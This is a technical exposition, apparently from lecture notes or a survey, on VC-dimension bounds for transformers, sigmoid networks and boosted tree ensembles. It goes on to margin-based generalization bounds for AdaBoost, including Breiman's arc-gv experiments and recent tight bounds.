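The VC bound for programs also grows when exponentials are allowed. For a program with k parameters that takes at most t steps of arithmetic and comparison, *On rates of convergence for sample average approximations without smoothness* (2026) gives a VC bound of 4k(t + 2). If the program may also compute exponentials, the bound in Anthony and Bartlett's textbook is t²k(k + 19 log₂(9k)). *Approximation Error Upper and Lower Bounds for Hölder Class with Transformers* (He, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) applies the second bound to softmax transformers with D blocks of fixed width and a fixed input length. Both t and k are then proportional to D, so the VC dimension is at most of order D⁴. The known lower bound, which comes from the ReLU layers, is of order D².

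This gap also appears in approximation. For functions of d inputs with |f(x) − f(y)| ≤ K|x − y|^α, where 0 < α ≤ 1, a version of the bump argument shows that an error of ε requires at least order ε^(−d/(4α)) blocks. He and colleagues' construction uses order ε^(−d/α). Even a VC bound of order D² would only raise the lower bound to order ε^(−d/(2α)).

### Softmax transformers on long inputs

*VC Dimension and Expressivity of Real-Valued Transformers* (Dooley, Yang and colleagues, 2026) proves that the VC dimension of a fixed-size softmax transformer is at most of order n⁴ as the input length n grows.

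Karpinski and Macintyre's general theorem does not apply directly, because ReLU units compute max{0, z}, which is not smooth at zero. Dooley and colleagues therefore write the classifier as one formula that lists every on-off pattern of the ReLU units. With L layers and d units per position, there are 2^(ndL) patterns. In each pattern, every ReLU is either zero or linear, so all functions in the formula are smooth. The formula is exponentially long, but the theorem's bound depends on its length only through a logarithm, which grows like n.

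Khovanskii's theorem also doesn't allow division, which softmax uses to make the weights add up to 1. New variables solve this problem too. If z_j is the score of position j and a_j is its attention weight, the equation a_j(e^(z₁) + … + e^(z_n)) = e^(z_j) defines a_j without division. Similar equations remove the division and the square root in layer normalisation, which rescales each vector. Each head has one score for every pair of positions, so there are order n² exponentials in total. Squaring this number, as for sigmoid networks, gives order n⁴.

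Dooley and colleagues also state a lower bound of order n, using a transformer that can compute any symmetric function of n bits, that is, any function that depends only on how many bits are 1. To switch between functions, they change the positional encoding, which adds a separate vector to the input at each position. The number of adjustable values therefore grows with n, but the proof of the n⁴ bound assumes it is fixed. If we count the positional encoding as parameters, the same proof gives an upper bound of order n⁶. If the number of parameters is fixed, recursive lookup gives a lower bound of order log n, because softmax attention with large enough scores imitates hard attention on any finite set of inputs.

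The n⁴ bound limits which functions such transformers can compute. With six symbols instead of two, there are on the order of n⁵ ways to choose how often each symbol occurs. A class that computes every symmetric function would shatter that many inputs, so for large n, softmax transformers with a fixed number of parameters cannot compute every symmetric function.

Khovanskii's theorem also bounds the number of crossings. If one input coordinate x moves from 0 to 1 and everything else stays fixed, the set of x where the label is 1 is a union of at most 2^(O(n⁴)) intervals. The transformer therefore can't extract binary digits of x much beyond the n⁴-th, by the same argument that limits bit extraction in ReLU networks.

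The bounds for hard attention and softmax are not directly comparable because Yang, Srebro and Li let W, L and T all vary, while Dooley and colleagues treat everything except n as constant. With W and L fixed, the hard-attention bound is of order log T, compared with n⁴ for softmax. But the n⁴ rate omits a large dependence on the size of the transformer. The proof uses n² exponentials for each head and each of up to W inputs, so the bound also grows at least like the square of the product of W and the number of heads.

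### Two-layer sigmoid networks

*New Gate, Weight and Wire Complexity Bounds for Sigmoid Neural Networks* (2026) leaves the general bound of order (UW)² in place but proves a much smaller one for networks with one hidden layer in which all weights are fixed and only the biases vary. If such a network has s sigmoid units, including the output, its VC dimension is at most 2s log₂(12s). For s = 100 this is about 2,050, while the general bound is about 100 million.

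The proof turns the exponentials into polynomials. For a fixed input x, a hidden unit with weights w_i and bias t_i outputs

1/(1 + c_i a_i), where c_i = e^(−w_i·x) and a_i = e^(−t_i).

Since c_i is constant, we can treat a_i as the parameter instead of t_i. Multiplying by all the denominators turns the test at the output into a polynomial of degree at most s in s variables. The Goldberg–Jerrum theorem then gives a bound of 2s log₂(4es), slightly less than the paper's.

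If all inputs are 0 or 1, we can also let the weights vary, because e^(−w·x) is then a product of the numbers e^(−w_j) for which x_j = 1. The paper uses this to show that a two-layer network with s hidden units and n binary inputs never needs weights larger than 2^(O(sn log(sn))) to compute a Boolean function. This approach fails with more layers, because the exponents in the second layer contain the outputs of the first.

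The VC bound implies that some functions need many units. The selection function takes a string of n bits and the index of one of them, and outputs that bit. If we fix the string, its contribution to each unit is a constant, so changing the string only changes the biases. The 2^n strings give every labelling of the n indices, so the VC dimension is at least n. A two-layer sigmoid network for this function therefore needs order n/log n units, or at least about 28,500 for n = 2^20. The previous bound, which Koiran derived from Karpinski and Macintyre's theorem, was of order n^(1/4), which is 32 for this n if we ignore the constant. That older bound remains the best known for deeper networks.

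Koiran also computed the selection function with on the order of √n sigmoid units in three layers. A three-layer network with s units can therefore have a VC dimension of order s² even when only its biases vary, so the new bound of order s log s cannot extend beyond two layers.

The paper's other results give further evidence that sigmoid units are more powerful than threshold units. For example, a three-layer sigmoid network can compute any symmetric function of n bits with order n connections. The first unit passes the fraction of ones through a sigmoid, and each later unit needs only one connection to read the result. A threshold unit can't transmit this fraction because it outputs a single bit. Threshold networks of any fixed depth need more than order n connections even to determine whether the number of ones is odd.

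### Remaining gaps

The table lists upper and lower bounds up to constant factors. As before, each lower bound holds for some networks of the given kind.

| Class | Upper bound | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|
| Hard-attention transformer | LW log(TW) | LW log(TW/L) |
| Softmax transformer, fixed number of parameters, input length n | n⁴ | log n |
| Softmax transformer, adjustable positional encoding, input length n | n⁶ | n |
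| Softmax transformer, D blocks of fixed width, fixed input length | D⁴ | D² |
| Sigmoid network, in terms of W | W⁴ | W² |
| Two-layer sigmoid network, s units, only biases vary | s log s | s |

The gaps are small in the rows where the tests are polynomials, either directly or after a substitution. In the other rows, the upper bound depends on the square of the number of exponentials. Khovanskii's theorem is so loose even for one variable that part of the gap may come from the theorem and not from the networks.

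### Transformers in use

The hard-attention results do not fully cover the transformers used in practice, which have softmax attention and usually normalise their vectors. The lower bound also holds for softmax, because softmax can imitate hard attention, but the upper bound does not. Yang, Srebro and Li also exclude layer normalisation, while Dooley and colleagues allow it.

Both papers assume exact arithmetic with real numbers, and the lower bound for hard attention depends on this assumption. In the recursive lookup, a single parameter stores one address for each layer. With 50 layers and a context of 1,000 tokens, that parameter needs about 550 bits, far more than the 16 or 32 that computers typically use.

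Counting bits, as for ReLU networks, gives a simpler upper bound of 16W if each parameter has 16 bits. This bound holds for softmax, any kind of normalisation and any context length. By comparison, LW log₂(TW) is about 2,000W for a billion parameters, 50 layers and 1,000 tokens, even without its constant factor.

Real computers also round their results, an operation that neither paper includes. Rounding is a step function, so in principle a network could use it to compute functions that it could not compute with exact arithmetic. Dooley and colleagues argue that language models do not exploit this, because storing their weights with fewer bits after training barely reduces their accuracy. That is evidence about the parameters that training finds, while the VC dimension depends on all possible parameters. The bit count allows for any fixed rounding rule, so it does not depend on this argument.

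## The VC dimension of boosted tree ensembles

A boosted tree ensemble only compares its inputs with thresholds and adds up constants. Its parameters never pass through an exponential, so we can bound its VC dimension without the very large factors that sigmoid and softmax bring in.

### Stumps on the real line

A decision stump is a tree with one split. On the real line, counting crossings gives a VC dimension of Ts + 1 for ensembles of T trees with s splits each, so weighted sums of T stumps have VC dimension T + 1. The upper bound holds because the label changes at most T times along the line, and a simple explicit construction gives the lower bound.

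T stumps can shatter T + 1 points x₀ < x₁ < … < x_T. Let y₀, …, y_T be the desired labels, each 0 or 1. We place the j-th stump's threshold between x_(j−1) and x_j, and have the stump output 0 to the left and y_j − y_(j−1) to the right. We also add y₀ to both leaves of the first stump. The sum at x_j is then y_j. For the labels 1, 0, 0, 1, for example, the sum starts at 1 and the three jumps are −1, 0 and +1.

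This proof needs leaves that can hold any constant, as in Telgarsky's definition of boosted trees. The original boosting algorithms instead combine stumps that vote +1 or −1, and the sign of the weighted total determines the label. The total to the left of all thresholds is the negative of the total to the right. If T is even, the alternating labels 0, 1, 0, …, 0 on T + 1 points require all T jumps to lie between the points, so the total would have to be negative at both ends, which is impossible. The VC dimension of these weighted votes is therefore T when T is even and T + 1 when T is odd.

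### Counting splits, leaf values and shapes

With several features, we can no longer reduce the trees to jumps along a line, but we can count labellings in three steps. We have T trees with s splits each, d ≥ 2 features and m data points. We multiply each tree's weight into its leaf values, so the output is a plain sum. At first we also fix each tree's shape, meaning which split or leaf follows each outcome of each split.

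1. A single-feature split sends a point to the right if x_i ≥ θ, for some feature i and threshold θ. Each feature allows at most m − 1 ways to separate the m points into two groups, and there are two further outcomes in which all points go the same way. That makes at most d(m − 1) + 2 ≤ dm outcomes per split, and at most (dm)^(Ts) for all splits together.
2. Once we know all the outcomes, we know which leaf each point reaches in each tree. The output at each point is then a sum of T leaf values, which is a polynomial of degree 1 in the T(s + 1) leaf values of the ensemble. By Warren's bound, varying the leaf values produces at most 2(2em/(T(s + 1)))^(T(s+1)) labellings.
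3. The number of shapes with s splits is the Catalan number C(2s,s)/(s + 1), which is 5 for three splits and 429 for seven. It is always less than 4^s, so letting the shapes vary multiplies the count by less than 4^(Ts).

If the ensembles shatter the m points, the product of these counts is at least 2^m. Taking logarithms, we get

m ≤ Ts log₂(dm) + 1 + T(s + 1) log₂(2em/(T(s + 1))) + T log₂(C(2s,s)/(s + 1)).

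(Warren's bound requires m ≥ T(s + 1), but smaller values of m are already below the final bound.) The VC dimension is therefore at most of order Ts log(dTs). Allowing all tree shapes adds less than two bits per split.

If splits can have any direction, each one tests whether a·x ≥ b and has d + 1 parameters. These splits are half-spaces, so by the Sauer–Shelah lemma they can divide m points in at most (em/(d + 1))^(d+1) ways. The first term of the inequality becomes Ts(d + 1) log₂(em/(d + 1)), and the VC dimension is at most of order dTs log(Ts). The number of features is now a factor in the bound, whereas for single-feature splits it appears only inside a logarithm, because choosing one of d features takes log₂ d bits.

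The same method works for categorical features, such as a person's country. If a split tests whether a feature equals a particular category, its number of outcomes is at most the total number of categories, however many data points there are.

### Why deep trees are not like deep networks

These bounds do not depend on the height of the trees. A chain of seven splits, each below the last, gives the same bound as a full tree with seven splits on three levels.

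In a ReLU network, the degree of a unit's test grows with each earlier layer. Every split of a tree, by contrast, tests the original input. At any depth, the test has degree 1 in the split's own parameters and does not depend on any others. The leaves contain constants, so the outputs never gain in degree either.

As a result, each parameter enters the count only once, as in a network with an effective depth of 1. Height matters only indirectly, because a tree of height h can have up to 2^h − 1 splits.

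### One hundred trees with seven splits

With T = 100, s = 7 and d = 10, the ensemble has 700 splits and 800 leaves. Solving the inequality numerically for single-feature splits gives an upper bound on the VC dimension of about 17,700 for fixed tree shapes and 18,700 for all shapes.

Telgarsky's general formula for semi-algebraic gates covers splits in any direction. The whole ensemble is a single gate with 700 tests. With the data fixed and the weights multiplied into the leaves, both the tests and the outputs have degree 1 in the parameters. There are 700 · 11 + 800 = 8,500 parameters, and with one layer and one gate, the formula gives

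6 · 8,500 · 2 · (ln 34,000 + ln(8e · 700)) ≈ 2.05 million.

This is about 115 times the bound for single-feature splits with fixed shapes. We can apply the three-step count to splits in any direction to see how much of the difference comes from the richer class.

| Splits | Method | Fixed shapes | All shapes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single feature | Three-step count | 17,700 | 18,700 |
| Any direction | Three-step count | 122,400 | 123,300 |
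| Any direction | Telgarsky's count, solved numerically | 561,000 | not covered |
| Any direction | Telgarsky's closed formula | 2.05 million | not covered |

The richer class accounts for a factor of about 7, and looseness for a factor of about 17. Within the looseness, a factor of 3.6 comes from the straight line Telgarsky uses to solve for the number of points. Another factor of 2 arises because the general count includes all 8,500 parameters for both the splits and the final signs, although 7,700 affect only the splits and 800 affect only the leaves. The remaining factor of about 2.2 comes mostly from omitting the division by the number of variables in Warren's bound.

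The three-step count can also be tightened. Adding a constant to all leaves of one tree and subtracting it from all leaves of another does not change the sum, so only 701 of the 800 leaf values are independent. Applying the Sauer–Shelah lemma to these 701 numbers lowers the bound of 18,700 to about 17,300.

For the boosted ensemble, counting sign patterns gives a smaller bound than counting the bits needed to store the parameters, whereas the reverse was true for the ReLU network with 784 inputs. With fixed tree shapes, 32 bits for each threshold and leaf value, and log₂ 10 bits for the feature in each split, the ensemble takes about 50,300 bits. This is nearly three times the sign-pattern bound of 17,700, which holds for parameters of unlimited precision.

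### Single trees

In *Generalization Properties of Decision Trees on Real-valued and Categorical Features*, Leboeuf, LeBlanc and Marchand (2022) analyse single trees by counting partitions of the data instead of labellings. A tree sorts the data into its leaves, and leaves with the same label form one group. With two classes, every partition into two non-empty groups corresponds to two labellings, since we can swap the labels. A class of trees therefore shatters m points exactly when it produces all 2^(m−1) − 1 such partitions.

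This leads to an exact result for stumps. With d real-valued features, their VC dimension is the largest whole number V for which

2d ≥ C(V, ⌊V/2⌋).

With ten features, C(6,3) = 20 and C(7,3) = 35, so the VC dimension is 6. Six points require ten features because there are ten ways to partition them into two groups of three, and each feature produces only one of these, which separates the three lowest values from the three highest. Proving that ten features are also sufficient is harder, because the same ten orderings of the points, one per feature, must provide the partitions of every size. Leboeuf and colleagues prove this with a graph-theoretic argument.

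The VC dimension of stumps grows only logarithmically with the number of features, and is 23 for a million features. Restricting the features or labels makes it smaller. For ten binary features it is 4, by a formula Yıldız found in 2015. Gey showed in 2018 that the 2d in the condition becomes d if points above the threshold must always get label 1. Ten real-valued features then give a VC dimension of 5.

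For larger trees, Leboeuf and colleagues work recursively. If the root sends k of m points to the left, a split on a given feature can send only the k points with the lowest values or the k with the highest. The left subtree partitions k points and the right subtree m − k, so their partition counts multiply. Summing over k bounds the number of partitions for the whole tree. For a fixed shape with L leaves, this gives a VC dimension of order at most L log(Ld). Earlier work had mostly considered binary features. For these, Mansour stated in 1997 that trees with N splits have a VC dimension between order N and order N log d. Later papers cite this as proved, but Leboeuf and colleagues point out that Mansour gave no proof.

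Soltani Moakhar, Laoaron and colleagues (2026), in *Active Learning for Decision Trees with Provable Guarantees*, turn the recursive result into an explicit bound. They need it to estimate how many labels an algorithm must request if it can choose which examples to have labelled. For trees of height at most h on d ≥ 2 features, the VC dimension is at most

10 · 2^h · (h + log₂ d).

For h = 3 and d = 10, this is 505. The three-step count lowers the bound to 74, because seven splits with leaves labelled 0 or 1 produce at most (10m)^7 · 2^8 labellings of m points. The true value is at least 24, since the top three splits can use one feature to separate four clusters of six points, and each of the four bottom splits can then act as a stump that shatters its cluster. Most of the looseness in 505 comes from the round constant of 10, since solving the inequality of Leboeuf and colleagues directly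 gives 97.

Leboeuf and colleagues also use their counts to prune trees, replacing branches that mostly fit noise with single leaves. They choose among the pruned trees using a VC error bound. In tests on 25 data sets, this worked better than two standard pruning methods and required no cross-validation. These results don't show that the bound is tight, because a bound that is far too large can still rank trees correctly.

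Some trees replace the sharp yes-or-no test with a probability. In the trees that Amaldi, Consolo and Manno study in *On multivariate randomized classification trees* (2021), each split passes a weighted sum of all features through a sigmoid to get the probability of going left. The sigmoid reintroduces exponentials, which lead to the same loose bounds as in the previous section. For D levels of splits and p features, Amaldi and colleagues prove a lower bound of 2^(D−1)(p − D + 3) for 3 ≤ D ≤ p + 2, under a further mild condition, and state an upper bound of order 2^(4(D−1))p². With three levels and ten features, the lower bound is 40 and the upper bound is 25,600 times an unspecified constant. For the corresponding trees with sharp splits, the three-step count gives an upper bound of 554.

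The proof of their upper bound treats products of sigmoids as a softmax of linear functions, which is generally wrong for trees with three or more levels. The order of the bound is still plausible. A tree with D levels has about 2^D sigmoids and 2^D·p parameters, and squaring the product of these two numbers, as in the general sigmoid bound, gives 2^(4D)p².

### Votes over an arbitrary base class

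Freund and Schapire, who introduced the boosting algorithm AdaBoost, proved a bound that doesn't require the base classifiers to be trees. Suppose that a boosting algorithm takes a weighted vote of T classifiers from a class of VC dimension V ≥ 2. The possible votes then have a VC dimension of at most

2(V + 1)(T + 1) log₂(e(T + 1)).

The proof also multiplies two counts. By the Sauer–Shelah lemma, each of the T classifiers can label m points in at most (em/V)^V ways. Once these labels are fixed, the ensemble's output depends on T weights and a threshold, which allow at most (em/(T + 1))^(T+1) labellings.

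For 100 stumps on ten features, V = 6 and Freund and Schapire's bound is about 11,450. Counting the split outcomes directly gives 2,011. For trees of any shape with seven splits, the three-step count gives V ≤ 84. Freund and Schapire's bound for 100 such trees is then about 139,000, compared with 18,700 from the direct count, even though the direct count allows arbitrary leaf values and theirs allows only 0 and 1.

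Most of the difference arises because the VC dimension gives only a loose bound on the number of labellings a tree can produce. For a tree with seven single-feature splits, this number grows at most like m^7. The Sauer–Shelah lemma uses only the fact that the VC dimension is at most 84, so it allows growth like m^84. Solving for m numerically instead of using the closed formula still gives about 99,000. Freund and Schapire's bound has the advantage that it applies to any base class, including ones whose growth function we cannot calculate.

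### How large the VC dimension really is

The bounds increase with every round of boosting. Some increase is unavoidable, since the VC dimension itself grows at least in proportion to the number of trees.

For single-feature splits, we can construct a large shattered set from the exact result for stumps. With ten features, a stump can shatter a cluster of six points. We give each tree its own interval of the first feature and place three such clusters one after another in it. Four of the tree's seven splits use the first feature to separate the three clusters from each other and from everything outside the interval. The remaining three splits each label one cluster. Each tree outputs 0 outside its interval, so it does not affect the other trees' points, and 100 trees shatter 1,800 points. The VC dimension of the ensembles with all shapes therefore lies between 1,800 and about 17,300.

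If splits can have any direction, each split can determine the labels of d points. We start with a step function of the first feature that alternates between 0 and 1 and has Ts jumps, which T trees can produce. At each jump, we place d points on the hyperplane where the first feature equals the threshold, as the corners of a simplex (a triangle in three dimensions). Tilting the split slightly can put any subset of these points on one side and the rest on the other, without affecting the points at the other jumps. The output is 0 on one side and 1 on the other, so the d points can get any labels. The ensemble therefore shatters dTs points, or 7,000 in the example.

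This construction also shows that splits in any direction can give a larger VC dimension than single-feature splits. With 100 features instead of ten, splits in any direction give a VC dimension of at least 70,000, while the upper bound for single-feature splits rises only to about 21,300.

### Crossings, regions and data

The ensemble in the example divides a straight line through the input space into at most Ts + 1 = 701 pieces, and each additional tree adds at most seven.

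In the whole input space, we can define a region as the set of inputs that reach the same leaf in every tree. There are 8^100, or about 2 × 10^90, combinations of leaves, but most of them contradict each other. For single-feature splits, Vidal, Pacheco and Schiffer (2020), in *Born-Again Tree Ensembles*, use a grid that gives a better bound. They extend every threshold across the whole space. If feature j has n_j different thresholds, the resulting grid has

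(n₁ + 1)(n₂ + 1)…(n_d + 1)

cells, and the output is constant inside each cell. With 700 thresholds spread evenly over ten features, this is 71^10, or about 3.3 × 10^18.

Carreira-Perpiñán and Hada (2023), in *Very fast, approximate counterfactual explanations for decision forests*, counted the regions of trained random forests, which average trees trained on random subsets of the data and features. They wanted to find the smallest change to an input that changes the forest's prediction, and an exact search would have to examine every region. On several small data sets, forests with single-feature splits exceeded a million non-empty regions after only a handful of trees. The number of regions grew more slowly in forests whose splits could have any direction, but those trees had at most eight levels, while the single-feature trees were fully grown and had average depths between 9 and 49. Boosted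 trees are usually much shallower than fully grown ones, so boosted ensembles should need more trees to reach such numbers.

Carreira-Perpiñán and Hada describe the number of regions as growing exponentially with the number of trees. This can only be true over a limited range, because the grid bound gives T trees with s single-feature splits each at most (1 + Ts/d)^d regions, where d is the number of features. This is a polynomial of degree d in T. But with hundreds of features, the difference between polynomial and exponential growth may not show up in any forest of practical size.

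Very few of these regions contain data. Each example lies in exactly one region, so m examples occupy at most m regions. In the experiments, forests with single-feature splits approached this limit after a few trees, so nearly every example was alone in its region. Forests with splits in any direction needed well over ten trees to approach it. Carreira-Perpiñán and Hada therefore search only the occupied regions, which takes less than a second for forests with single-feature splits.

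A single tree can fit any labels once every example has its own region, because each region is a leaf with its own value. In an ensemble, the regions share leaf values, so separating the examples does not guarantee that the ensemble can fit every labelling. Suppose that 100,000 examples all lie in different regions of the 100-tree ensemble. If we keep the splits fixed and vary the leaf values, the outputs depend on only 701 independent numbers. By the Sauer–Shelah lemma, the ensemble can then produce at most about 2^6,028 of the 2^100,000 possible labellings.

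## Margin bounds for boosted classifiers

The VC bounds for boosted ensembles grow with the number of trees, so they predict that boosting will eventually overfit. Experiments in the 1990s often showed the opposite. Schapire, Freund and colleagues (1998), in *Boosting the Margin*, ran AdaBoost on a 26-class letter-recognition data set. A single tree misclassified 13.8 percent of the test examples. After five rounds of boosting, the training error was zero and the test error was 8.4 percent. After 1,000 rounds, the ensemble had more than two million tree nodes, but its test error had fallen to 3.1 percent.

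Both ensembles fit the training data perfectly, so a bound that depends only on training error and size is lower for the one with five trees. Schapire and colleagues explained the result by how lopsided the votes were. Suppose the labels are −1 and +1, each voter h_t outputs one of them, and the weights a_t are positive and add up to 1. The vote is f(x) = a₁h₁(x) + … + a_T h_T(x), and the margin of an example (x, y) is y·f(x), the total weight of the voters that are right minus that of the voters that are wrong. The margin lies between −1 and 1 and is positive when the vote is correct. With more than two classes, it is the weight of the correct label minus that of the most popular wrong one.

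After five rounds on the letter data, 7.7 percent of the training examples had a margin below 0.5. After 100 rounds, none did.

### How AdaBoost raises margins

AdaBoost keeps a weight for each training example. In each round, a weak learner returns a voter h_t with weighted error ε_t, and AdaBoost adds it to the ensemble with coefficient α_t = ½ ln((1 − ε_t)/ε_t). It then multiplies each example's weight by e^(−α_t) if h_t classifies the example correctly and by e^(α_t) otherwise, and rescales the weights so that they add up to 1.

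After t rounds, AdaBoost gives each example a weight proportional to e^(−A·margin), where A is the sum of the coefficients so far. The examples with the smallest margins therefore have the largest weights. This remains true once every margin is positive, so AdaBoost continues to focus on these examples after the training error reaches zero.

If the weak learner has edge γ, meaning that ε_t ≤ 1/2 − γ in every round, then the fraction of training examples with margin at most θ is at most

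((1 − 2γ)^(1−θ) · (1 + 2γ)^(1+θ))^(T/2).

For θ < γ, this shrinks exponentially with the number of rounds T. In practice, the weighted errors tend to rise towards 1/2 as AdaBoost puts more weight on harder examples, so assuming a fixed edge is an idealisation.

### Why the number of trees drops out

A small random sample of the voters can approximate a weighted vote with large margins. Suppose we draw N voters with replacement, each with probability equal to its weight, and give them equal votes. On any fixed example, the sampled vote is an average of N independent values of ±1 with expected value f(x). By Hoeffding's inequality, the sampled vote's margin is smaller than the full vote's margin by θ or more with probability at most e^(−Nθ²/2). If the full vote's margin is 1/2, 37 draws give the right label with probability at least 99 percent, regardless of the number of voters in the full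 vote.

Suppose the voters come from a finite class H. There are at most |H|^N possible samples, so the error bound for finite classes covers all sampled votes at once. To transfer it to f, Schapire and colleagues use a threshold of θ/2 for the sampled margin. If f misclassifies a new example, the sampled margin is probably below θ/2. If f has a margin above θ on a training example, the sampled margin is probably above θ/2. Each of these fails with probability at most e^(−Nθ²/8). With probability at least 1 − δ, the true error of every vote f is therefore at most

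(fraction of training examples with margin ≤ θ) + 2e^(−Nθ²/8) + √(ln(N(N + 1)²|H|^N/δ) / (2m))

for every θ > 0 and every N. The number of trees T does not appear. A larger N makes the imitation more accurate but increases the number of possible samples. With N = (4/θ²) ln(m/ln|H|), the added terms are of order √(ln m · ln|H| / (θ²m)). For an infinite base class of VC dimension V, they are of order √(V ln²(m/V) / (θ²m)).

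### A comparison with a size-based bound

Suppose each tree has seven single-feature splits on ten features, each feature has 255 possible thresholds, and each leaf votes +1 or −1. There are 2,550 possible splits, 429 tree shapes and 2⁸ ways to label the leaves, so ln|H| is at most 7 ln 2,550 + ln 429 + 8 ln 2, or about 66.5.

To get a size-based bound, we follow Freund and Schapire and multiply two counts. There are at most |H|^T ways to choose the T trees, and each choice gives at most (em/T)^T labellings of m points. We substitute the product for Π(m) in the bound √(2 ln Π(m)/m) + √(ln(1/δ)/(2m)). The table compares the result with the added terms in the margin bound for a million examples and δ = 0.05.

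| Trees | Size-based bound | Margin bound, θ = 1/2 | Margin bound, θ = 1/4 | Margin bound, θ = 1/10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.04 | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.37 |
| 100 | 0.13 | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.37 |
| 1,000 | 0.39 | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.37 |
| 10,000 | 1.20 | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.37 |

The margin bound is smaller from about 50 trees onwards if all margins exceed 1/2, and from nearly 1,000 trees onwards if they only exceed 1/10. Schapire and colleagues write that the margin bound only starts to be meaningful with tens of thousands of training examples, and that AdaBoost performs much better than the bound predicts.

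### Breiman's objection

If two ensembles use equally complex voters, the margin bounds on test error are lower for the one with larger margins. Breiman (1999), in *Prediction Games and Arcing Algorithms*, proved a sharper bound based on the smallest margin in the training data. He tested the idea with arc-gv, a variant of AdaBoost that sets its coefficients so that the smallest margin approaches its largest possible value. With trees of 16 leaves, arc-gv produced higher margins than AdaBoost but did worse on test data in almost every case. Breiman concluded that the margin explanation was incomplete.

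In *How Boosting the Margin Can Also Boost Classifier Complexity*, Reyzin and Schapire (2006) repeated the experiment with 500 rounds and found the same pattern on all five of their data sets.

| Data set | Smallest margin, AdaBoost / arc-gv | Test error (%), AdaBoost / arc-gv | Average tree depth, AdaBoost / arc-gv |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 0.61 / 0.64 | 2.46 / 3.04 | 7.86 / 9.71 |
| Ionosphere | 0.77 / 0.97 | 3.46 / 7.69 | 7.23 / 8.89 |
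| Digits 1 and 7 | 0.88 / 0.95 | 0.96 / 1.76 | 7.41 / 7.47 |
| Digits 4 and 9 | 0.49 / 0.53 | 2.04 / 2.38 | 6.70 / 7.39 |
| Splice | 0.42 / 0.46 | 3.18 / 3.45 | 6.67 / 7.12 |

They also noticed that arc-gv built deeper trees, although all trees had 16 leaves. Limiting the depth reduces the number of possible tree shapes, so arc-gv was in effect choosing from a larger class. Its individual trees also overfitted slightly more. On the breast cancer data, for example, the gap between test and training error was 4.1 percentage points per tree for arc-gv and 3.5 for AdaBoost.

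This makes the results compatible with the margin theory, but the bounds still don't predict them. There are about 9.7 million tree shapes with 16 leaves, so specifying the shape takes at most 23 bits. For the ionosphere data, with 34 features and 315 training examples, the 15 splits take about 200 bits and the leaf labels another 16. Limiting the depth can therefore reduce ln|H| by at most about 10 percent. The smallest margin was 26 percent larger for arc-gv, which lowers Breiman's bound by 37 percent because it depends on 1/θ². The bound therefore still favours arc-gv, whose test error was more than twice as high. (Each ionosphere test set had only 36 examples, so the size of that difference is uncertain.)

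Reyzin and Schapire then used stumps, which all have the same shape. After 100 rounds, arc-gv had the larger smallest margin on three of the five data sets, but AdaBoost had a much larger average margin on all five (0.27 against 0.07 on breast cancer, for example) and a lower test error on four. This suggests that the whole distribution of margins matters more than the smallest one. Wang, Sugiyama and colleagues (2011) reached a similar conclusion by proving a bound that depends on the margin distribution and is always sharper than Breiman's.

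### Closing the gap for AdaBoost

Gao and Zhou (2013) proved a bound that holds whether all margins are large or some are small. If all margins exceed γ and the base class has VC dimension V, their bound is of order V ln(m/V) ln m / (γ²m), omitting the term for the confidence level. Høgsgaard and Larsen (2025), in *Improved Margin Generalization Bounds for Voting Classifiers*, reduced the logarithmic factors to ln x · (ln ln x)², where x = γ²m/V.

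In November 2025, Larsen and Schalburg, in *Tight Margin-Based Generalization Bounds for Voting Classifiers over Finite Hypothesis Sets*, settled the question for finite base classes. If a fraction τ of the training examples have margin at most θ, the true error exceeds τ by at most order

√(τ ln(e/τ) ln|H| / (θ²m)) + ln(θ²m/ln|H|) · ln|H| / (θ²m),

again without the confidence terms. A lower bound from 2020 matches this unless m is larger than exponential in a power of |H|. The proof uses the same random samples of voters as that of Schapire and colleagues. Sampling can make a vote look better or worse than it is, and the original proof counted only the changes that weaken the bound. Larsen and Schalburg also keep those that go the other way, which nearly cancel the others.

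Trees with real-valued thresholds form an infinite class. For such classes, Høgsgaard (2026), in *Tight Generalization Bound for AdaBoost*, proved in July 2026 that AdaBoost's true error is at most of order

V ln(mγ²/V) / (mγ²) + ln(1/δ) / m

after at least ln(m)/γ² rounds, if the weak learner has edge γ. That many rounds bring the fraction of training examples with margin at most γ/2 below 1/m, so there are none left. For γ = 0.1 and 10,000 examples, this takes 922 rounds.

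The rest of the proof is a new margin bound for votes. The idea came from Høgsgaard's work with ChatGPT 5.5. A vote is *bad* if its margin exceeds γ on all m training examples but its true error is at least ε. We want to show that there is probably no bad vote.

1. Draw a second, imaginary sample of k examples, where k is εm/2 rounded down. If a bad vote exists, it misclassifies all k of them with probability at least ε^k. The probability that a bad vote exists is therefore at most ε^(−k) times the probability that some vote has margin above γ on the whole first sample and at most 0 on the whole second sample.
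2. Pool the m + k examples. Every set of k examples is equally likely to be the second sample. Call a set *separable* if some vote has margin at most 0 on that set and above γ on all the other examples. There are at least ((m + k)/k)^k ≥ (2/ε)^k sets of size k, so the second sample is separable with probability at most (ε/2)^k times the number of separable sets. Multiplying by ε^(−k) leaves 2^(−k) times that number.
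3. Suppose the separable sets shatter j of the pooled examples. Then for every pattern of j signs, some vote has margins above γ where the sign is + and at most 0 where it is −. After subtracting γ/2, these margins have an average correlation of at least γ/2 with the signs. If the signs are coin tosses, the subtracted constant contributes nothing on average. The correlation of a vote is an average over its voters, so some single voter does at least as well. But the best voter from a class of VC dimension V reaches an average correlation of only order √(V/j) with j coin tosses. Hence j is at most D = cV/γ² for some constant c.
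4. By the Sauer–Shelah lemma, there are at most (e(m + k)/D)^D separable sets. The probability that a bad vote exists is at most 2^(−k) times this, which is below δ once k is of order D ln(m/D) + ln(1/δ). Since ε is about 2k/m, this gives the bound.

The second sample is so small that we can require a bad vote to be wrong on every example in it. This creates a gap of γ between the margins on the two samples, which we need in step 3. Standard proofs use a second sample as large as the first, and a bad vote is wrong on only some of its examples.

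The logarithm in AdaBoost's rate is unavoidable in the worst case. A lower bound from 2023 shows that AdaBoost's error has exactly this order for some distribution and weak learner. The bound holds if γ is below some constant, V is at least of order ln(1/γ), and m lies between order V/γ² and a double exponential in V. Other boosting methods can avoid the logarithm. Høgsgaard and Larsen prove that a majority vote of three AdaBoost classifiers, each trained on a separate sample, has an expected error of order V/(γ²m), which is the best possible for any boosting method that knows only V and γ.

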